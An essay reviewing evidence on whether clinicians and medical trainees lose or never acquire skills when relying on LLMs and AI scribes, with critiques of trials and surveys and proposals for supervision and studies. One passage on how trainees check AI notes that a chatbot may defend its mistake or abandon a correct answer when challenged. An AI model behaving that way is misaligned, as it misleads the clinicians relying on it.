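Some skills may not be worth keeping. Few people think that accountants should practise long division by hand, for example. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* describes a view that deskilling is an inevitable part of making healthcare more efficient, with electronic records and clinical guidelines as earlier examples. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI with calculators and autopilot.

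A closer parallel is gallbladder surgery. Surgeons now remove most gallbladders through small cuts, using a camera (laparoscopy), so many younger surgeons have done few open operations. Patients recover faster after laparoscopy, and it would be wrong to give them a large wound just so their surgeon could practise. But a surgeon who finds heavy bleeding or dense scarring may have to switch to an open operation. The remaining open operations are therefore often difficult, and hospitals still need someone who can do them well.

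Accepting some skill loss might make sense if AI is available often enough. Suppose AI raises detection by eight percentage points when it is on, and unaided detection falls by six points when it is off. If AI is available for 90% of patients, endoscopists will find an adenoma in 6.6 more patients per 100 than they did before (0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 6). Overall detection rises as long as AI is available for more than about 43% of patients. With the Polish figures, overall detection falls however often AI is available, because detection with AI was also lower than before. The case for letting this skill lapse therefore depends on AI having a real benefit, which Budzyń and colleagues question.

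Counting the cancers prevented would be a better test of AI than counting the adenomas found. HMP Global Learning Network reports a conference study in which 0.11% of patients in the AI era developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy, compared with 0.21% in an earlier group. If AI caused that improvement, it would easily justify some loss of unaided skill. But like the Polish study, this one compared two periods, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

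Both sides use aviation as an example. Van de Sande and colleagues mention autopilot as a technology people learned to trust, while Budzyń and colleagues cite evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills. Passengers are probably safer overall with autopilot, but they still need a pilot who can land the plane when the autopilot fails.

A skill is safer to give up if the tool rarely fails, its failures are obvious, and someone else can take over. Calculators largely meet these conditions, although a nurse still needs enough arithmetic to notice that a dose is ten times too high. Current LLMs meet them poorly, because a wrong diagnosis or an invented drug can look correct. A doctor can safely forget how to format a referral letter, but she needs to remember which drugs are dangerous in kidney failure so that she can check an LLM's draft before signing it.

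## Trainees who learn with generative AI

A trainee who has always had an LLM to ask may never learn which drugs are dangerous in kidney failure, unlike a doctor who learned this and later forgot it. The gap may go unnoticed as long as the LLM is available.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the terms deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling together. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review by Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) in the New England Journal of Medicine, applies the terms to trainees who use LLMs and proposes a way to supervise those trainees.

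### Never learning a skill, and learning it wrong

Abdulnour and colleagues think learners can benefit from handing rote tasks to AI, because this leaves them more working memory for harder thinking. The risk comes when they also hand over the harder thinking, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* calls cognitive outsourcing. It isn't always obvious which tasks are rote for a beginner. One of the Ontario residents, for example, discovered a gap in his understanding while copying out a list of medications.

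An invented case shows how never-skilling could happen. Dr Novak, a new resident, often admits patients with low blood sodium. The right treatment depends on the cause, since a dehydrated patient needs fluid and a patient with heart failure usually needs less of it. To find the cause, a doctor has to examine the patient and interpret the urine tests and the drug list. Dr Novak pastes the results into an LLM instead. It gives the right cause and a sensible plan for 30 patients in a row, and her supervisor hears 30 competent presentations. The next patient has heart failure, but Dr Novak leaves the patient's swollen ankles out of her prompt because she has never learned that they matter. The LLM suggests dehydration, and Dr Novak gives the patient fluid.

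In that case the LLM's earlier answers were all correct, whereas mis-skilling starts with wrong ones. For example, older textbooks warned doctors not to give cephalosporins, a large family of antibiotics, to anyone allergic to penicillin, but most of these patients can safely take many cephalosporins. A student whose LLM repeats the old warning whenever she asks could learn it as a rule and for years give surgical patients with a penicillin allergy a less suitable antibiotic, even when she has no LLM to consult. A better model would correct the mistake only if she thought to ask again.

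A doctor who never learned a skill may get stuck without the tool and ask for help, whereas one who learned a wrong rule (mis-skilling) will probably carry on with confidence. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career. A cardiologist with 20 years' experience may know little about a rare skin disease, and would depend on an LLM's account of it nearly as much as a student would.

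### Why a trainee's gap stays hidden

A doctor needs another way of reaching the right answer to catch a wrong one. Suppose a student can diagnose 40% of a set of cases alone, a specialist can diagnose 85%, and an LLM's errors are spread evenly across the cases. Even if the student and the specialist always kept to their own correct diagnoses, the student could catch only 40% of the LLM's errors and the specialist 85%. The student could look up the other cases, but she would first have to suspect an error.

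Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed erroneous LLM answers to clinical scenarios. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports an experiment with an AI image aid that compared radiography students with the whole group of readers. Correct AI feedback raised the students' accuracy by 13.0 percentage points, close to the whole group's 13.4, but incorrect feedback lowered it by 9.6 points, twice the whole group's 4.8.

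Supervisors on a ward may not see how much residents who use an LLM differ in skill. Suppose an LLM is right for 90% of patients, and two residents follow it every time. Working alone, one would be right for 80% of patients and the other for 50%. With the LLM, both are right for 90%. Their mistakes also look the same, because both copied them from the LLM.

*AI In Dental Education* describes a never-skilled graduate as someone who progressed through training without learning to reason independently, because AI repeatedly did the reasoning for them. It blames the programme more than the student. A school that promotes students based on work they can do only with AI cannot tell what they can do without it.

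### What supervisors can ask

Abdulnour and colleagues adapted an existing teaching method, DEFT, for conversations with trainees who have used AI, and called their version DEFT-AI. *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of their review, describes the steps. The table shows how they apply to Dr Novak's patient.

| Step | What the supervisor does | With Dr Novak |
|---|---|---|
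| Diagnosis | Asks for the trainee's own reasoning, the prompts she used, and whether the AI changed her mind | Asks what she thought was causing the low sodium before she consulted the LLM |
| Evidence | Asks what supports and contradicts the diagnosis, and what the AI's limitations are | Asks which findings point to dehydration, and whether the LLM knew about the swollen ankles |
| Feedback | Helps her identify gaps in her knowledge and in her use of AI | She realises that she did not know what to look for or what to put in the prompt |
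| Teaching | Works on those gaps | They examine the patient together and go through the causes of low sodium |
| AI recommendation | Advises her on future use | Asks her to work out the cause in her next ten cases before consulting an LLM |

In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, 2026), the final recommendation can range from supervised practice with AI to independent use with self-monitoring.

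The questions depend on the trainee admitting that she used AI. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides from a US teaching hospital, warns that if supervisors don't openly demonstrate how they use AI, residents will use it "badly — and privately". Even an honest trainee may struggle to say what she thought before she read the LLM's answer, and she can repeat its explanation as if it were her own. The review's summary also mentions asking learners to present cases without AI, which is a better test of whether Dr Novak can work out the cause of low sodium herself. No published trial seems to have tested whether trainees supervised with DEFT-AI learn more.

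The review also describes two styles of working with AI. A "centaur" divides the work, for example by letting an LLM summarise old notes but making the diagnosis herself. A "cyborg" drafts and refines each part of the work with the LLM. The review recommends working as a centaur when the task is risky or uncertain, and as a cyborg when it is well defined and low-risk.

This is reasonable advice for protecting patients, but the risk to the patient is a poor guide to what a trainee should practise. Writing an assessment of a stable patient with a chest infection is low-risk, but it is also how a new resident learns to write one for a deteriorating patient. For trainees, a better question is whether they can already do the task unaided.

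### Second-year students who consulted a chatbot

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden et al., 2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through a diagnostic case in a web application. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again.

Among 185 students, accuracy rose overall, and it rose most among those who had done worst before using AI. It improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94. AI therefore appears to have harmed more than a quarter of the students whose accuracy changed. No group ranked the diagnoses twice without AI, so some students might have changed their answers for better or worse anyway. Weak students also had more room to improve, and some may just have been unlucky the first time.

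The students who improved and those who got worse both gave the AI higher ratings for influence than students whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students could not reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because a student can correctly report that AI influenced her without having an opinion on whether it helped. Asking students whether the chatbot had made their ranking better or worse would have tested this conclusion directly.

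The study measured how students performed with AI available, and it didn't test them later without it. A student who moved the right diagnosis to the top of her list may have followed the chatbot's ranking without learning why the diagnosis belonged there. The results are still worrying for training, because the students who gained most from AI have the most left to learn and the strongest reason to keep relying on it.

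### Medical trainees tested after studying with an LLM

Researchers have studied students' opinions of learning with LLMs more often than how much the students learn. *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients* reviewed 23 studies of simulated patients that run on LLMs. All 23 assessed user experience, and five assessed learning.

The most informative medical trial also has some of the most positive results. *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 100 medical students to two ways of practising clinical interviews. One group interviewed an AI patient while an AI tutor asked them questions, such as whether they had asked about something important or responded to the patient's feelings. The tutor never revealed the diagnosis. The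 other group worked without an LLM, using material from the same cases that was revealed step by step. After two practice sessions, both groups interviewed an AI patient without a tutor. Ninety-five students finished the trial.

| Result in the final exam | Practised with AI patient and tutor | Practised without an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Exam score | 71.8% | 55.6% |
| Communication (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 2.64 |
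| Correct initial diagnosis | 84% | 86% |

Of the specific behaviours, the groups differed most in expressing empathy, where the tutored group was 31 percentage points ahead. Tutored students were also more likely to ask about drug allergies. They kept doing both when nobody was prompting them.

The exam favored the tutored group because they had already interviewed AI patients twice, while the others had not. The system's own evaluator also rated communication. The trial doesn't show whether tutoring improved or weakened diagnosis, because a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 16 percentage points worse to 12 points better.

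*Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* reports a smaller trial in which 44 second-year students prepared for pathology discussions both with and without a custom version of ChatGPT matched to their course. Teachers rated the students' preparation and contributions to the discussion higher when the students had used the tool. The difference in scores on a delayed memory test was not statistically significant. Of the 26 students who left comments, 16 said that preparing with the tool took longer, so extra study time may explain some of the benefit.

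In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, Hong, Huang and Gao (2026) randomised 45 first-year residents in Quanzhou, China, to three groups, each of which studied for 21 hours over three weeks. The first group used textbooks and websites, the second used ChatGPT-4o alone, and the third used ChatGPT-4o and had a weekly hour in which a senior doctor corrected the chatbot's answers. Out of 150 questions, the groups answered an average of 110.6, 119.9 and 128.4 correctly, respectively.

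The statistics behind this apparent advantage for AI with a teacher are inconsistent. The paper reports a P value of 0.02 for the overall difference in one place and about 0.0002 in another, while a recalculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives about 0.05. The description of the online exam also doesn't mention a ban on ChatGPT, so the exam may not have measured unaided knowledge.

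The trial by Hong and colleagues offers mild reassurance about mis-skilling. ChatGPT-4o answered only 14 of the 30 image questions correctly, yet residents who studied with it alone averaged 21.4 on those questions, and residents who used no AI averaged 20.3. If the first group had absorbed many of its errors, they should have scored lower.

The longest follow-up comes from a non-randomised study, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention* (Padmavathi, Murugan and colleagues, 2026). Indian medical students studied one group of antibiotics from textbooks and, at least a month later, another group with ChatGPT, Gemini or NotebookLM. Under supervised exam conditions a month after each session, they scored 7.8 out of 30 on the drugs studied from textbooks and 15.5 on those studied with AI.

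This is a large difference, but AI may have had little to do with it. The second group of drugs may be easier to remember. The students had also taken the full series of tests once already, so they knew more tests would follow and could revise for them. Padmavathi and colleagues accept that their results don't prove AI caused the improvement, and call for randomised trials with equivalent topics.

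### Two experiments outside medicine

Most of the medical studies found gains in learning, but researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found a loss among software engineers. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that the researchers gave 52 engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. On a later quiz about what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. Anthropic had little commercial reason to look for this result, which makes it somewhat more credible.

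In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to AI improved learning among 211 US undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI and gave them ChatGPT accounts running on GPT-4o. On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, and the students who had been allowed AI also wrote better essays without it that day.

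The two experiments set people different goals. Contractor and Reyes told undergraduates that their main task was to learn and that their performance would affect their pay, whereas the engineers had to produce code. A resident with six notes to finish before she can go home is more like the engineers. The undergraduates used the time they saved to read, but she may not, because the hospital might give her another patient.

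### Uses of AI that preserved learning

How the undergraduates used the AI seems to have affected their results. Based on ChatGPT logs, Contractor and Reyes classed 61% of AI users as working with the AI, mainly by asking it to explain things, 9% as having it do the work for them, and 27% as doing both. Students who had ChatGPT do the work submitted better essays on the first day, but that advantage had disappeared when they wrote unaided a week later. Those who used it for explanations kept an advantage in the tests.

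However, only about 70% of the participants who were allowed to use AI did so. If half of all participants were allowed to, 9% of AI users is about seven people. The students also chose how to use AI, so those who let ChatGPT write their essay may have been less interested in the subject to begin with.

The medical trials fit the same pattern. Yang and colleagues built a tutor that asked questions and withheld the diagnosis, so students had to work it out themselves. In the ultrasound trial, the residents with the highest scores had a teacher who corrected the AI's answers. Students in the study by Padmavathi and colleagues associated good recall with interactive explanations, and they associated letting AI do their thinking with passive reliance on its answers.

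None of these trials randomly assigned medical trainees to use the same LLM either as a tutor or as a source of direct answers. Such a trial would be cheap to run. Both groups could work through the same 20 cases, with the tutor instructed to ask for the trainee's diagnosis before commenting. A month later, both groups could take the same test without AI.

### Scribes, guidance and tests without AI

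The US seems to have no national rule on whether students and residents may use ambient scribes, so schools and hospitals decide. Bowker and colleagues advised against scribes for all but the most advanced trainees, while *From authoring to editing* sets out skills for trainees who use them.

A sensible policy would depend on what the trainee still has to learn. A student who is learning to take a history could write the whole note and then compare it with the AI scribe's, as the Yale students did. A resident who already takes reliable histories could let the scribe draft the history and write the assessment and plan herself. Supervisors also judge trainees partly by their notes, and from a scribe's note they can learn what people said in the room but little about how the trainee interpreted it.

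Guidance for educators mostly concerns how to discuss AI with trainees. A handout from the US academy of allergy specialists, AAAAI (2026), recommends DEFT-AI for doctors training in the specialty, and UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* introduces it to teaching staff. The handout lists the first four steps but omits the recommendation on future AI use, the step where a supervisor would tell a trainee to work without AI for a while. CHEST Physician reports that the 2025 Millennium Conference recommended using AI for coaching, tutoring and reflection while preserving essential clinical skills.

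*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that access to AI in clinical care should perhaps be restricted until trainees have basic competence. This would ensure they practise, but a general ban would be hard to enforce. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* cites an Austrian study of 438 students in which 80% had used AI for their studies or assignments, most commonly to have concepts explained and questions answered. A ban would also take away AI tutors that seem to help. It makes more sense to restrict tools that do the task a trainee is meant to learn, and to lift the restriction skill by skill. A resident might use an LLM freely for discharge letters while still working out every case of low sodium alone.

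Programmes could have trainees record an answer before they see the AI's, as Hayden and colleagues did. The first answer shows what the trainee can do unaided, and if some of the AI's advice is wrong, the final answer shows whether she resists it. A trainee who gives up correct answers after seeing wrong advice needs different teaching from one who could not answer correctly alone.

A short test would be too imprecise for decisions about individuals. If a resident gets 14 of 20 unaided cases right, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 46% to 88%. Schools would need to collect unaided answers throughout the year or use longer exams. Examiners would also have to ensure that the trainee had no access to an LLM, because she could copy her first answer from it.

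### What would demonstrate never-skilling

No published study seems to have shown never-skilling in clinicians who trained with LLMs. The experiments with software engineers and students lasted only hours or weeks, and people who learn less from one task may make up for it in the next. The Kraków colonoscopy study followed trainees for much longer, but it tested an image aid and included only six endoscopists. Those who had trained with AI did better than the others when working without it.

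A convincing study would start with trainees who lack a skill and follow them for as long as people normally take to learn it. Learning to write an assessment of a newly admitted patient, for example, might take the first year of residency. The researchers would randomly assign whole residency programmes to use an LLM for the task or work without one, because residents in the same hospital would share tools. They would also need usage logs, because residents in the comparison group might use ChatGPT on their phones, which would hide any difference between the groups.

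At the end of the year, everyone would assess the same simulated patients without AI, and examiners would score the results without knowing who had trained with it. Lower scores in the LLM group would show that those trainees had learned less so far. To justify the word "never", the researchers would have to test them again after a year or two of ordinary practice, when they could have caught up.

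Such a trial is feasible. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a loss of 5 points would matter. If residents' scores were independent, a trial with about 63 residents in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. Residents in the same programme tend to have similar scores, which might double the number needed to about 125 in each group. That is six or seven programmes of 20 residents per group.

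Programmes may be unwilling to give up a popular tool for a year. Researchers could instead compare hospitals that introduced it at different times, using exams that residents already take without AI. This evidence would be weaker, since early adopters may differ in other ways and multiple-choice exams don't test how someone assesses a patient. Researchers would also have to wait, because the first US students to have ChatGPT throughout a four-year medical degree started in 2023 and will not graduate until 2027.

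## What clinicians report about their own reliance and skills

Trials that could demonstrate never-skilling would take years. In the meantime, much of the public discussion of clinicians' skills relies on surveys of how worried they are. In June 2026, Lenharo reported that 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI, although the survey question was less personal than this description suggests.

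### The question behind the 77%

The figures come from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). The research firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses from online panels between 11 and 14 March 2026. The report gives no response rate. It words the question as "How concerned are you about deskilling?", which doesn't specify whose skills are at risk. A doctor could be concerned about her residents or her profession without expecting to lose any skill herself. The published percentages also don't separate slight concern from serious concern.

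With so few people, the 7-point difference between doctors and nurses could be due to chance. Even if the panels were random samples, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to 16 points.

News reports, such as TechTarget's *Survey*, also give two figures of 74%, one for concern about deskilling and one for concern about hallucinations. Both come from the same 355 clinicians, whose answers to two separate questions happened to produce the same percentage. The deskilling figure combines the doctors and nurses.

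Wolters Kluwer publishes UpToDate, one of the references that clinicians in the survey used to check AI answers. The company therefore has a commercial interest in clinicians being wary of general chatbots, although that doesn't make the figures wrong.

In its 2026 survey, the American Medical Association asked physicians how concerned they were that AI tools would lead to loss of skills in themselves, in their colleagues, and in current students and residents. The association counted physicians as concerned if they chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

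| Survey | Respondents | Whose skills | Share concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolters Kluwer | 203 doctors | Not specified | 77% |
| Wolters Kluwer | 152 nurses | Not specified | 70% |
| American Medical Association | 1,163 physicians | Their own | 28% |
| American Medical Association | The same physicians | Their colleagues' | 40% |
| American Medical Association | The same physicians | Students' and residents' | 70% |

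The 28% figure is the best available estimate of what the 77% figure appeared to measure. It also has weaknesses, since the report gives no response rate and about 500 of the 1,692 participants did not answer the question behind it. The AMA's headline figure of 88% includes physicians who were only mildly concerned about skill loss.

Physicians have good reason to worry more about trainees than about themselves, because trainees have more left to learn. Their greater worry about colleagues is harder to justify. Physicians are one another's colleagues, so if the sample represents the profession, physicians as a group can't be at lower risk than their colleagues. Some may underestimate their own risk, or they may have been thinking of their weakest two or three colleagues when they answered.

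Pennic (2026), in *Wolters Kluwer Report*, reports that 53% of nurses in the 2025 edition of the survey feared that overreliance could erode clinical decision-making skills. The rise to 70% is also not good evidence that worry among nurses has increased sharply, since it may be due as much to the different wording as to any change on the wards.

### Early-career and senior clinicians

In the American Medical Association survey, 35% of physicians with less than ten years in practice were concerned about losing their own skills, compared with 21% of those with more than 30 years. Younger physicians have longer careers ahead of them, have had less time to consolidate what they know, and may use AI more. Primary care physicians (34%) were more concerned than surgeons (24%), perhaps because a chatbot can't do much of a surgeon's work.

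A separate survey, described in Wolters Kluwer's *AI survey insights* (2026), also found that deskilling was a leading concern among early-career clinicians, but they worried less than experienced clinicians about AI being biased or inaccurate. That is unfortunate, because the least experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were the most easily misled by wrong suggestions.

The early-career physicians in the AMA survey had already finished residency. The best evidence on how doctors still in training see their own reliance comes from interviews.

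### How clinicians say they check

Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 doctors training in general practice in Germany between March and June 2026, out of 48 they had contacted. Fifteen of the 17 used AI at least several times a week, mostly ChatGPT or the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference platform. The researchers do not report the model versions.

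Nine trainees described using AI to confirm an assessment they had already made, which resembles cognitive forcing without software to enforce it. Twelve compared AI answers with guidelines or standard references, and six checked the sources the AI cited. Six questioned the AI further, which is a weaker check because a chatbot may defend a mistake or change a correct answer when a user objects.

Nine clinicians relied on their own medical knowledge to spot errors. One of them pointed out that this works only if the doctor already knows enough to notice a mistake. Another said that general practitioners often work alone and are more tempted to accept an answer when they have no colleague to discuss it with.

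Fourteen of the trainees said that the decision remained the doctor's. Three admitted that an AI answer had strongly influenced them or had come close to doing so. Eleven feared that doctors would lose the ability to think independently, and eight feared a loss of factual knowledge. Most described a future risk, but one said their memory was already declining because they could look things up at any time. The same trainee thought the younger generation was very influenced by AI.

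Trainees in their first three years talked more about AI's effect on independent thinking, while those later in training talked more about uncritical reliance. With 17 people, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Researchers know less about when clinicians skim drafts. In the Irvine interviews, Guo and colleagues showed clinicians examples of edited notes and asked what would lead someone to make such changes. This is a good way to study editing, but it reveals little about drafts that nobody read. Doctors who sign drafts unread would also have had little reason to volunteer. The researchers invited 99 frequent users and informatics specialists, and 30 took part, including two of the study's co-authors.

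Some clinicians in the Irvine interviews limited their reliance on the AI scribe by using it only for sections of the note they trusted it to write. One who worked in psychiatry called its assessments and plans "severely lacking" because they missed what patients meant but did not say.

Other interviews suggest why clinicians might review AI-written notes only briefly. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (2025) liked the time they saved and the attention they could give patients, but many disliked how long the notes were and how much editing they needed. One intensive care doctor in *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* would use a scribe if it needed minimal editing, but probably not otherwise. A doctor who adopts a scribe on that condition has a reason to review its notes quickly.

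Some clinicians also rely on AI notes to recall details of a visit that they would not have captured themselves, according to *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*. This helps a doctor finishing her notes in the evening, but if she remembers the visit by reading the draft, her memory is no longer an independent check on it.

### Perceived and measured documentation time

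Doctors should find it easier to report how long they spend on notes than how many errors they miss, since they experience all of that time. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), a UCSF study, compared physicians' impressions with EHR logs. It included 310 physicians who had started using Ambience Healthcare's AI scribe between December 2024 and February 2025. About 90 days later, 252 of them (81%) answered a survey about how the scribe affected their documentation time.

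| Answer | Share of the 252 physicians |
|---|---|
| Significantly decreases time | 32.5% |
| Somewhat decreases time | 54.0% |
| No impact | 9.5% |
| Somewhat or significantly increases time | 4.0% |

Most physicians (86.5%) thought the scribe saved them time, and average documentation time in the full sample did fall, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour of appointments. But individual physicians' answers were not significantly associated with the measured change in their own documentation time (odds ratio 0.975 per minute, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.01).

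A physician's answer indicated little about how much documentation time that physician had saved. The model estimated a 31% chance that a physician whose documentation time had not changed would say the scribe significantly reduced it. The chance was 43% for a physician who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, nearly as much as the average physician had originally spent on notes.

"No association" could still be too strong a conclusion, because the confidence interval is compatible with no relationship but also with a ten-minute saving nearly doubling the odds of a more favourable answer. The logs are also an imperfect standard because they record the total change in a physician's documentation time, which depends partly on how complicated her patients were in those weeks, while the survey asked only about the scribe's effect. The researchers suggest that some physicians felt relief at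 not having to remember the visit and experienced it as saved time. Those physicians may have benefited from the scribe, but if a clinic gave them more patients because of their answers, they would not have the extra time to see them.

When few clinicians answer a survey, the results may also not represent everyone who was asked. In *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, 209 of 947 clinicians replied (22%), and 165 of those (79%) said that the scribe had improved the quality of their documentation. Depending on what the other 738 thought, the share among all 947 could be anywhere from 17% to 95%. Respondents also estimated that they saved six minutes per encounter, compared with the half-minute measured in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, though the clinics and tools may have differed.

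### Missed errors and lost skills

Errors are harder for doctors to report than time because they don't know about the errors they missed. Five of the German trainees said they had noticed few or no hallucinations in their own work. They would have had the same impression whether they asked questions that the AI answers well or accepted its mistakes without noticing.

Clinicians' confidence is also a poor guide to how well they use AI. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 73% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source, and 77% said they verified AI output. Neither figure measures how many errors they catch. Most of the physicians who let through flawed draft replies to patients also trusted the drafts, and the medical students' ratings of AI's influence did not indicate whether it had helped them.

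A doctor can notice some loss of skill, such as struggling to recall a dose she used to know. She is less likely to notice that she considers fewer diagnoses than she did two years ago, particularly if the AI always suggests the ones she leaves out.

People can also worry about skill loss when none has occurred. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 68% of patients were concerned about deskilling, compared with 74% of clinicians. Patients have no clinical skills to lose and no inside knowledge of their doctors' abilities, so their concern must come from elsewhere, such as the news or common sense. Clinicians' concern may come partly from the same sources, especially after the publicity given to the Polish colonoscopy study. In *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, one respondent wrote that AI makes emergency physicians lazy and causes them to lose skills, but this was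 an opinion given in a survey of attitudes, and nobody had measured those physicians' skills.

A low level of worry does not show that skills are intact either. The late-career physicians who were least concerned about their own skills may have skills too well established to fade, or they may not have noticed a decline.

### Pressure to accept, tasks to keep and the time saved

Surveys are much better suited to questions about working conditions and preferences, which clinicians know first-hand. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* describes Black Book Research's August 2026 poll of 202 nurses. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, 57% said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 56% said managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context.

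Those answers suggest a cause of overreliance that experiments on attention can't detect. A nurse may know the AI is wrong but follow it anyway because disagreeing takes longer and may get her into trouble, and training her to spot errors would not help with that. However, the poll covered risk alerts and staffing software as well as AI drafts, and only 51% of the nurses used ambient scribes. To learn about drafts, a hospital would have to ask staff specifically whether they feel free to reject one.

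Clinicians also describe which parts of their work they want to keep. Eleven of the German trainees thought AI could not replace the relationship with patients, and five said the same of practical skills such as physical examination and ultrasound. In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, a small set of pilot interviews, all the physicians agreed that AI should not replace them as decision-makers. But doctors are willing to hand over some clinical work. When the American Medical Association asked how AI could affect well-being and burnout, 70% chose offloading or replacing some clinical tasks.

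These preferences are a useful starting point for deciding what to practise, but they don't show which skills are most at risk. Clinicians who use a scribe will still talk to patients and examine them, but they may no longer compose assessments, a skill the trainees did not list as irreplaceable.

In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 61% of respondents said AI made it possible to spend more time on patient care, 23% said it did not, and 16% didn't know. More time on patient care could mean longer conversations with each patient or more patients seen. Kuhn cites a large multisite study in which scribes modestly reduced documentation time and visits rose slightly, so some of the saved time may have gone to extra patients.

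UCSF did not require physicians to see more patients in return for the scribe, and its researchers warn that such a requirement could cancel the gain in well-being. It could also leave physicians less time to read drafts. A clinic can count extra visits in its appointment system, but it has to ask its physicians whether they felt able to refuse them.
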